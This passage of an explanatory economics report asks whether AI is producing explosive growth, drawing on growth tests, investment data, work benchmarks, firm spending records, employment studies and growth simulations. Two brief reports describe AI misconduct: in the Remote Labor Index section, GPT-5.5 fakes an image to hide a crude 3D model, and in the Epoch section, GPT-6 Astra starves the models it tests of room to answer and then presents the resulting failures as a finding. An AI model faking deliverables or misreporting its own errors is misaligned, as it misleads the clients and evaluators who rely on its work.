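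The test for missing growth is to look where measurement errors would show up. Suppose airlines buy scheduling software that improves much faster than statisticians record. They would carry more passengers with what looks like the same inputs, so their measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus checked detailed industry data for 1987 to 2014. Only computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growing 8% a year, and he found no general acceleration elsewhere.

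That check can't detect unrecorded improvements in what consumers buy, such as phones. Nordhaus argued that these purchases, about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), are too small to matter. If statisticians underestimated their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, growth in the whole economy would be 0.25 percentage points higher, ten times the 0.025 points he calculated. That is a quarter of the 1% annual productivity growth he found between 2000 and 2014, but still far too small to amount to explosive growth.

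Nordhaus counted two of the six tests as weakly positive, the same two as before. His data end in 2015 or earlier, before firms began using large language models.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues the scoreboard with 12 indicators, which the lab updates monthly. These are the results of 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
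|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity and in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
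| Contradictory | None |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that there is "no decisive evidence" of a transformation so far. In an earlier version of its page, the lab graded real interest rates as neutral and gave the other 11 indicators the same grades as in July.

The lab expects interest rates to rise for two reasons. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates, and firms will pay more to borrow if investing in machines brings higher returns. Nordhaus had expected rates to fall to zero.

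The lab grades each indicator using a statistical rule. It fits a straight-line trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from it. It then simulates many paths the indicator could have taken after 2019 if the trend had gone flat in 2010. The evidence is strong if the indicator's average over the latest year is higher than 95% of the simulated values, mild if it is higher than between 80% and 95% of them, and contradictory if it is in the bottom 20%.

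Because the comparison assumes a flat trend since 2010, an indicator can get a "strong" grade just by continuing to rise as it did before. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. They are evidence that capital and software have long been growing in importance, but they don't show that AI has sped this up.

Six of the 12 indicators scored mild or strong, but two or three would be expected to do so by chance even if all 12 had really stayed at their 2010 levels. The excess is harder to interpret than it looks because three of the six measure overlapping parts of the same capital stock.

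### What the lab leaves out

The lab uses three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information's share of capital. It leaves out σ, although everything else depends on it, because up-to-date and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also leaves out unrecorded growth for now because no one publishes regular estimates of it.

The lab also drops the ratio of capital to output as a sign of substitution. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise at an increasing rate. The lab agrees that firms might build a lot of capital before automation has spread far enough to raise output much. But once growth comes from machines that keep improving, each unit of capital should produce more and more, so the ratio should fall.

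Much of the disagreement is about how to count capital. Nordhaus counts it by performance, so a computer that is twice as fast counts as two. In his model with a σ of 1.25, the ratio of capital to output, measured this way, grows 32-fold as capital's share of income rises from 40% to 80%. After that, the ratio can only triple before it levels off. If every computer counts as one regardless of speed, the ratio eventually falls by 10% a year, the rate at which Nordhaus assumes capital improves. The same transformation could therefore raise or lower the ratio, depending on how capital is counted.

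### Other reasons for a rising capital share

Capital's share of income gives the strongest result on both scoreboards, but it is hard to interpret. Nordhaus measured it as all income except employees' pay, which includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. More expensive housing therefore raises capital's share even if no machine replaces a worker. His figures for non-farm businesses avoid most of this problem, but they still include the mixed income of the self-employed. He treated the measured rise as an upper limit.

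Depreciation can have a similar effect. A firm that switches from machines lasting 20 years to software lasting four must earn more each year just to replace its capital, and the extra earnings count as capital income even if the owners are no richer.

Market power is another possible cause, as it is for the software firms in Bontadini and colleagues' data. A company that can raise its prices without losing many customers will pay a smaller share of its revenue in wages, even if it employs the same people to do the same work.

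### Following a dollar down the supply chain

A company's own accounts can make its product seem to require almost no human labour, because the people who made the parts work for other companies. The Stanford lab therefore calculates the share of spending on a product that eventually goes to capital, including capital at every supplier. It calls this the *network-adjusted private capital share*.

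Suppose a server sells for $100:

1. The manufacturer pays $60 for chips and $10 in wages, and keeps $30 for its owners.
2. The chip company receives the $60. It pays $30 for materials and $15 in wages, and keeps $15.
3. The materials supplier receives the $30. It pays $25 in wages and keeps $5.

The manufacturer has $40 left after paying its suppliers, and $30 of that, or 75%, goes to capital. Across the whole chain, workers and owners each receive $50, so capital's share is 50%.

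A share of 100% would mean that machines, and the machines that make them, could be produced in growing numbers without any paid human labour. In the lab's July results, the share for electronics was flat or slightly declining, and the highest share in any industry was flat and below its peak from earlier this century. This is evidence against the idea that computer production is already becoming independent of human labour.

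A rise in capital's share would be harder to interpret than this steadiness. If the chip company doubled its price and the manufacturer passed on the increase, the server would cost $160 and workers would still receive $50. Capital's share would rise from 50% to 69%, although making a server would take the same amount of human work.

### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

The supply-chain share matters because a sector that needs little labour could eventually outgrow the rest of the economy, even if it starts small. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an online forum essay, bases this argument on the Industrial Revolution, when land was the scarce input.

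The essay relies on a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who fitted a growth model to centuries of British data. From about 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly. If production had still depended on land as much as before, land would have become relatively scarce and rents would have risen sharply. Rents stayed almost flat, so land must have become less important to production. The essay attributes this to steam power, which let coal replace wood, animal feed and the land that supplied them. Towns and early industry had been growing since 1600, but the need for land had held them back.

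The essay divides the question of whether AI could replace human labour into two parts: whether the AI sector can grow to be most of the economy, and whether its whole supply chain can run with little labour.

The effect of substitution would appear late in national totals. Suppose a sector with 2% of output grows by 30% a year because the supply of workers no longer limits it, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. Total output grows by about 2.6% in the first year, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. After eight years the sector makes up 12% of output and the whole economy is growing by 5.5%. After 16 years the sector makes up half of output and growth is 16%.

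The example keeps relative prices fixed. In reality the sector's products would probably get much cheaper, and its share of spending would then grow only if customers substituted towards them with a σ above one. A supply chain without workers is therefore not enough for the sector to dominate the economy. The essay leaves open how large the sector could become. According to the essay, people use labour in far more varied ways than they used farmland, and labour's share of income had not declined much in the 2020s.

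The essay calls the labour share of AI's supply chain the most uncertain number in the argument and says no one has seriously tried to estimate it. The Stanford lab's figure for electronics is a partial estimate because it covers only hardware. A full estimate would also need to include software development, data centre construction and electricity generation.

### What investment in AI implies

Companies have to decide how many data centres to build long before the results appear in productivity statistics. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses these decisions to infer what managers expect from AI.

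Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 add up to about $755 billion, equal to 2.4% of US GDP, although some of the money goes to other countries. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies expect at least to break even, and they work out how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending:

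1. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the companies had $620 billion of it.
2. In their model, the amount of capital that firms want is proportional to productivity. If productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of X, firms want X times $620 billion.
3. The companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. It has to pay for the expansion and for four years of wear, which makes X about 2.7.

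The total includes Wachter and Wachter's own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, as none of the companies has published a forecast for that year. The result doesn't depend heavily on this estimate, since X would be about 2.4 even if spending in 2027 only matched the forecast for 2026.

The AI sector produced roughly 3% of output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% probability. If both occur, AI makes up 39% of the economy and GDP is 58% higher than it would otherwise have been (the paper's introduction says about 40%). The 5% is based on investment data, but most of the 58% comes from the extra jumps. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not as an estimate.

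The model also assumes how easily inputs and goods can replace each other. Within each sector, σ between capital and labour is one, so capital's share of the sector's income never changes. Total output is simply AI output plus all other output, as if more AI services could always make up for fewer houses or haircuts, so no bottleneck can form. Wachter and Wachter say that uncertainty about further jumps allows for growth hitting a wall. But in their model every jump adds its full amount to GDP, whereas with a σ below one each would add less than the one before.

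Managers may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the companies that laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers turned out to need. Or the five companies may be overspending because each hopes to win a market that can't support all of them. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity is large for every company, ranging from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't settle the matter, because a company that expected to take over its rivals' customers would expand even if AI became no more productive. Conversely, cautious managers or firms protecting a monopoly would invest less than the technology justifies.

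Even if the managers are right, investment alone can't show whether AI replaces people, because a data centre can be profitable whether its AI makes a law firm's employees more productive or replaces them.

### Thresholds that past data cannot show

The main objection to all these tests is that an economy could look normal until shortly before it changes completely. In an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter argues that self-improving AI would affect the economy only after crossing a threshold, which makes the effect "almost by definition invisible" in earlier data. Task models support a version of this objection, because labour's share can stay high until machines learn the last essential task. British land rents from before 1750 would likewise have been a poor guide to the effects of steam power.

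In another forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant replied that periods of accelerating growth tend to persist, as do periods of stagnation. Rich economies had grown slowly for about 40 years, so the participant thought a take-off soon was less likely than longer historical trends suggested, and put the delay at 20 to 40 years or more. The participant agreed that Nordhaus had used a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions.

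The reply is evidence against an early take-off only if the next acceleration has similar causes to earlier ones. The same participant thinks population growth may have driven acceleration in the past. If so, slow growth in recent decades may be weak evidence about machines that could do the work of extra people.

Nordhaus expected the economy to "flash warning signals" long before labour's share vanished. His simulation gives decades of warning, but only because σ is above one from the start. If σ is below one now and rises when machines learn the last few essential tasks, the warning might last only as long as it takes to build the machines. National totals would be among the last figures to change, because an AI sector that had stopped needing workers would show up first in labour's share of income in its own supply chain, while the sector was still too small to affect the growth of the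 whole economy.

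## Trials and workplace data on AI systems

An AI sector that had stopped needing workers would show up in individual tasks and companies before it showed up in national totals. Tests, trials and company records now cover many tasks and companies. The AI systems involved were released after the data behind older estimates of σ was collected. But different sources measure different kinds of substitution. Tests of single projects measure substitution within a task, company records can also reflect substitution across tasks, and employment figures combine both with the effects of people changing jobs and customers changing suppliers.

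### Whole projects for a paying client

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests whether AI can replace a freelancer on a complete project. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 jobs from freelancers on Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care firm. According to Scale Labs' results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

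When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects the evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, which would probably score higher.

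Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer models also had better tools, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised each draft. The spending limit rose from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 every time, each success would cost about $950, while the freelancers charged $633 on average. The true cost is lower because many runs stop before the limit. A client could reduce it further by giving AI only the kinds of project it does well, which in the first round included sound effects, logos and reports.

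Somebody also has to find the acceptable work among the failures. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for this and calibrated it on older AI models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its 3D model was crude, but a judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the file.

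An AI with a low success rate saves little labour if a person has to check all its work. Suppose a designer needs ten hours to do a project from scratch and one hour to check an AI's attempt. If the attempt isn't good enough, she does the project from scratch herself.

| Attempts that are good enough | Designer's hours per project |
|---|---|
| 8.3% (Opus 4.8) | 10.2 |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | 9.4 |
| 50% | 6 |
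| 90% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

She would do better without Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 saves her about 6% of her time. In practice she could save more by repairing some failed attempts instead of starting again. Going from 90% to 100% halves the remaining work, but she still spends an hour checking each project unless she trusts the AI enough to stop.

### Why other tests give higher scores

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how experienced professionals helped design the tasks, and how graders compared AI output with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 47% in these comparisons, close to parity with the professionals. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes part of the difference between GDPval's results and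 those of the Remote Labor Index to GDPval's detailed task descriptions, since real clients leave much unsaid.

Later GDPval results are hard to compare with that figure. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal second version of the test, but the gain alone does not show how often the model matches a professional.

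Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor built the test and runs the leaderboard. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three benchmarks. They expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. An employee also has to find out what the task is, who has the files and which of the client's requests contradict each other.

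The research organisation Epoch AI tried to include more of this by testing AI on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% does not measure how close the models came to replacing anyone. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

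When AI does pass the threshold, replacement can be quick. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues also removed the chart task from the test. That is reasonable for a test of what AI cannot yet do, but the average score now leaves out some of the work AI has already taken over. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models and found that none met the standard for employees.

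Labour's share could fall abruptly if machines suddenly learned the last few essential tasks, so it matters whether AI improves in jumps. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Such gradual progress would give office workers some warning. The study is much weaker evidence about nurses or electricians, because it covers only text-based tasks that language models can attempt.

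### Work that needs hands

In February 2026 a different team, whose lead author is also named Hong, published a randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices. The 153 participants had to do practical work, so the trial tested whether information could make up for a lack of hands-on skill. Participants with AI help did not do significantly better on the main measure.

A low σ between information and manual skill would produce this result. Someone who can't prevent contamination in a cell culture may gain little from a better explanation of why it matters. But the result would be the same if the advice was poor or the novices didn't know what to ask. The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more.

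A trial of this size could also miss a useful effect. Suppose it has two groups of 76 people, and 10% of the group without AI succeeds. The trial would probably detect an increase to 30% with AI, but it would miss an increase to 15%, a 50% improvement, about five times out of six.

With robots, AI systems could do physical work as well as give instructions. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, accounting for 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Yet they are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices follow past trends, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

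For much physical work, then, cost may be a more immediate obstacle than a lack of intelligence or suitable hardware. Nursing and general repair are exceptions, since current robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled environments. Anthropic also finds that robots' abilities have grown slowly. Of the physical work still beyond robots at the start of a year, about 2% has typically come within their reach by the end of it. At that pace, the remaining work would take about 34 years to halve. AI that designed better or cheaper robots would speed up both trends.

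Robots currently compete with workers on cost in few tasks, so estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) from current data could greatly understate how readily firms would switch to robots if they were cheap.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

AI can make a worker faster without replacing them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* cites a call-centre experiment with about 5,000 workers, in which scripts from an AI system raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%. To handle the same number of calls, the centre would need about 12% fewer hours of work. But if support became cheaper, the centre might answer more calls instead, so the experiment cannot show what happens to jobs.

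Software development is further along. Output of code changes roughly doubled among the 802 developers studied by He and colleagues (July 2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) measured both coding activity and releases, the versions that developers finish and publish. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

A bottleneck would explain the difference. Suppose a team can write 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 13. With AI, the team can write 28, but the reviewers can still check only 13. Finished output rises by 30%, and 15 unchecked changes join the queue every week. More AI coding wouldn't raise finished output further until the team hired reviewers or automated the reviewing.

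Those numbers assume a σ of zero between writing and reviewing, but the gap doesn't prove that σ is low. Suppose that coding activity rises to 2.8 times its old level in a CES production function, while the effort put into every other stage stays the same. The value of σ that gives 30% more releases depends on how much of the original cost was coding:

| Coding's share of the cost of a release | σ that gives 30% more releases |
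|---|---|
| One half | About 0.3 |
| One quarter | About 1 |
| One sixth | Infinite |

If coding was only a sixth of the cost, almost tripling the amount of code would raise total output by 30% even if more code could fully make up for less testing or design. Inferring a bottleneck therefore requires the cost of each stage as well as the two growth rates. The calculation also uses 180% as a typical figure, although it is the top of the range.

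The gap could have other causes. Developers using AI may split their work into smaller changes, or write code that they later delete, so that activity rises more than useful work does. Some teams release on a fixed schedule and put more into each version. New projects may not have reached their first release. Or users may not want more releases. If reviewing is the bottleneck, changes should wait longer for approval and companies should compete harder for people who can review them.

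### Spending on freelancers and on AI

Company accounts show what firms do with AI when they spend their own money. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from thousands of American firms to test whether those that relied on freelancers replaced them with AI. Stevens works for Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, so a finding that AI saves money is good publicity for his employer. Ramp's customers may also be keener on new software than other firms.

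The study works in three steps:

1. It selects firms that paid for freelancers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in both of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.
2. It divides them into four groups by the share of their spending that went to those sites, from under 25% to over 75%.
3. It compares how spending on freelancers and on two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, changed in each group up to the third quarter of 2025.

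Firms in the top group cut freelancers' share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the firms that had relied on freelancers least, while AI's share rose by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by three cents of extra AI spending in this group, and by 30 cents in the group below it. The exact figure for the top group is unclear, because dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, and the paper's claim of a 20- to 25-fold saving implies four or five.

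Spending shares can also fall without anyone losing work. Suppose a young company spends $80,000 of its $100,000 budget on freelancers. Three years later it has an office and a $200,000 budget, and still spends $80,000 on freelancers. Their share has halved from 80% to 40%. Firms that spent over 75% of their money on freelancers in a single quarter were likely to spend a smaller share later, with or without AI. Stevens acknowledges one warning sign of this, which is that the top group had spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, before ChatGPT.

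The data leave out some costs too, which would make the replacement look cheaper than it was. The AI figures exclude Google, Microsoft and Meta, because the payment records don't separate their AI products from everything else they sell. They also exclude the engineers a firm hires to make AI work. A firm may have put its best freelancers on the payroll, in which case their pay would be missing as well.

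Replacing freelancers does not appear to be the main reason firms buy AI. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance sites' share of all spending in the data fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. The AI companies' gain was more than five times the freelance sites' loss. The rest of the AI spending may have replaced employees or other software, or paid for work that nobody did before.

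Even a perfect version of this study would not give σ, which measures how much more work firms would hand over to AI if it became cheaper. The ratio of three cents to a dollar measures only how cheap AI is at the work they have already handed over. A firm that replaces $100 of translation with $3 of AI might have no other work that AI can do, or it might be about to replace its whole marketing department.

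*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* summarises another study with Ramp's data, which followed employment at nearly 22,000 firms. Among firms that adopted AI, the third that spent most on it had 10.2% more employees after two years, and much of the growth was in entry-level jobs. But these firms spent an average of only $33 a month per employee, or about $40,000 a year for a company of 100 people, which seems too little to have caused the hiring of ten more. Firms that expect to grow may buy more software and also hire more people. If so, AI and workers would look like complements in this comparison even where AI was replacing people.

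### Young workers in exposed jobs

In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In an earlier version of the work, based on American payroll data, they had found declines of up to 13%. If the two figures are comparable, the gap has widened as AI has improved.

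The gap can be 19% even if fewer than 19% of exposed jobs disappeared. If employment fell from 100 to 90 in exposed jobs and grew from 100 to 111 elsewhere, the gap would be 19%, and about half of it would come from the growth elsewhere. Some of the people missing from exposed jobs may also have taken other work.

Remote work could also explain the fall in entry-level employment, because it makes junior staff harder to train and it spread slightly before generative AI did. Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined job postings and new hires in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, they concluded that remote work explains the fall better than AI does. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that AI can do. The correlation between the two measures is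 0.7, so they share about half their variation.

Interest rates are another possible cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to invest in growth, and software companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, had relied on low rates to grow fast. When such companies slow down, they can stop hiring graduates more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff, which would also produce a gap between young and older workers.

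Neither explanation rules out AI as a contributing cause. If interest rates were the main cause, the gap should shrink after rates fall. If remote work were the main cause, the gap should be small in companies that brought everyone back to the office. A gap that kept widening in the tasks where AI was improving fastest would be evidence that AI was contributing.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, we could infer little from it about σ for labour in general. The earlier edition found that employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was broadly stable, so AI may replace juniors while making their managers more productive. Wages also moved little. Economists need a change in relative pay to calculate how readily firms substitute one kind of worker for another, but firms here seem to have hired fewer young people instead of paying them less.

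AI's effect on a job also depends on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025) found that automating the expert parts of a job opens it to more people but lowers its pay, while automating the simple parts raises pay but leaves fewer people able to do the job. Satellite navigation, for example, lets people drive taxis without spending years learning the streets. Employment in a job can therefore rise because a machine has replaced its most valuable skill.

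### Direct estimates of σ for AI

A few studies estimate σ from recent AI data, but their results are very uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures substitution between computing and researchers at four AI companies, using 27 yearly observations. Its first estimate is 2.58, which would make the two easy to substitute for each other. Its second is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that computing cannot replace researchers at all.

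The two estimates differ in how they measure computing. The first counts all the computing that a company uses for research. The second counts how many experiments the company can run on models near the size of its best ones. Suppose a company has enough computing for 100 such experiments. If its computing grows tenfold, but so does the computing needed to train its best models, it can still run only 100. The first measure has then risen tenfold and the second hasn't changed. The paper says that it isn't obvious which measure is correct and that the data have reliability problems.

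Even a reliable figure would answer a narrower question, because much of the computing in these companies runs experiments that researchers design. If AI systems began designing experiments too, computing would replace researchers in a way rarely seen in past data.

A calibrated model from March 2026 instead estimates the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). The estimate is 1.17 with a standard error of 1.64, so values from zero to above four all fit the data. Almost all the information comes from one imprecise figure, the decline in the extra pay that education brings.

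### Prices, organisation and AI systems are still changing

The long-run σ describes how firms respond to a lasting price change once they have had time to adjust, with the technology held fixed. In most trials participants get AI for free, so researchers can compare work with and without it but can't see how use changes with price. In company data the price changes, but the AI improves at the same time. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate rose more than sixfold in under a year. A client who moved more work to AI over that period may have been responding to the quality, the price or both.

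Firms also need time to reorganise. A newspaper may first use AI to write the same articles with the same editors, and only later redesign its editing process around AI. Data from the first stage would understate the long-run σ. But early adopters might also overestimate what AI can do, and if they later rehire the people they replaced, the early data would have overstated σ. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, criticises some occupation-level estimates for treating substitution as a fixed property of the technology when it partly depends on how firms organise work.

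Schubert (2025) found that firms that shifted further towards remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI in a larger share of their job advertisements. A 10-percentage-point larger shift went with a 0.4-percentage-point rise in that share. One likely reason is that people who work apart have to write down what they used to explain in person, and a firm can give the same written instructions to an AI system. Two firms with identical software and wages could therefore have different values of σ if only one of them wrote down its procedures during the pandemic.

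## Simulations of future growth and the elasticities they assume

No trial or company record gives a reliable long-run σ for AI, so economists studying how fast the economy might grow have to assume one. In *calibrated simulations*, they take some parameters, such as σ, from other research, adjust the rest until the model reproduces past growth, and then run the model forward.

A model can match the past closely and still have the wrong σ. Suppose one economist assumes a σ of 0.3 and another assumes 0.5, and each then chooses the rate of improvement in machines that gives 2% growth over the past 70 years. Both models will match past growth, but they may give very different forecasts. A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most, but it isn't independent evidence that they are true.

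### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti start with the past. They use their task model, in which σ measures substitution across tasks, to split total factor productivity growth in US private business from 1950 to 2023 into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline is how fast people get better at their own tasks, plus everything unrelated to automation, such as better products. Machines improve faster than people, but this helps only with the tasks that machines do, so capital's share of income sets the weight. The calculation takes three steps:

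1. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. Some of that came from automation, because workers who lose tasks to machines can concentrate on the tasks that remain. In the model, this adds the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, which adds 2.4% at a σ of 0.3 and leaves a baseline of about −0.1%.
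3. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average. For the equation to balance, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The second step assumes that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers quickly do calculations that would take a clerk hours, but most robots can't cross a cluttered room that a toddler can. If the assumption holds, −0.1% is an upper limit on the baseline and 3.6 points is a lower limit on the machines' lead. If firms mostly automated tasks that used little labour, automation contributed less than these figures suggest.

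The automation rate is the weakest number. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has always needed and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true automation rate were half as high, the lower limit on the machines' lead would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation had contributed much.

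The share of past growth due to automation also depends on what counts as automation. Handing a task to a machine adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1987, retail, software and car manufacturing would have lost 50% to 57% of theirs. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

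The 87% also depends on σ, falling to 57% at a σ of 0.1 and rising to 134% at 0.5. A figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. At a σ of 0.8, the same formula implies that productivity would have fallen by more than 5% a year without it. That is hard to believe, so the accounting is some evidence that σ is well below one, unless ChatGPT's task labels overstate how fast automation spread.

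### Why they chose a σ of 0.3

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour include the effect of firms automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat them as upper limits on σ across tasks. The estimates they cite range from 0.3, the average that one literature review recommends, to 0.7.

An upper limit of 0.7 is as consistent with a σ of 0.6 as with one of 0.3. *The Slow Singularity*, an article in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes an earlier draft that used a σ of 0.5 in the example of unlimited cognitive work, which put the gain at 50% instead of 18%.

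Their other argument is that information technology's share of US private-business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computers also took over new tasks in those years, which should have raised their share. The fall is good evidence of a low σ for the work computers did then, but weaker evidence about AI systems that draft contracts or write software, because most of the spending on those came later.

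### How research speeds up automation

In their simulations of future growth, Jones and Tonetti make automation depend on new ideas. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Output then rises and funds more research, in a loop they call a flywheel. Because research uses the same mix of inputs as everything else, automating production automates research to the same extent.

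New ideas also get harder to find. With the parameters they use,

growth rate of ideas = constant × research spending ÷ (stock of ideas)³

so each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. The flywheel has to overcome this drag as well as the bottlenecks in production.

Whether it succeeds depends on a number they write as Φ (phi). Suppose machines' share of tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it. If Φ is below one, growth settles at a steady rate. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. They estimate it from recent data:

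Φ ≈ [0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ 3%

The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection" to fit the low baseline. The 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. Putting other values into the formula shows how much the answer depends on σ and on the automation rate:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
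|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same effect on Φ as raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4%. At the 1.7% rate, a σ of 0.5 is enough to make steady growth eventually explode. But higher values of σ imply an implausibly negative past baseline, so the cells on the right fit the historical accounting less well.

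### What they project

In the slower of their two scenarios, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 points a year faster than people. In the March draft, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. That gain was 19% in the January draft. In slides for his alumni talk in May, Jones gives 2.6% for growth and 15% for the income gain.

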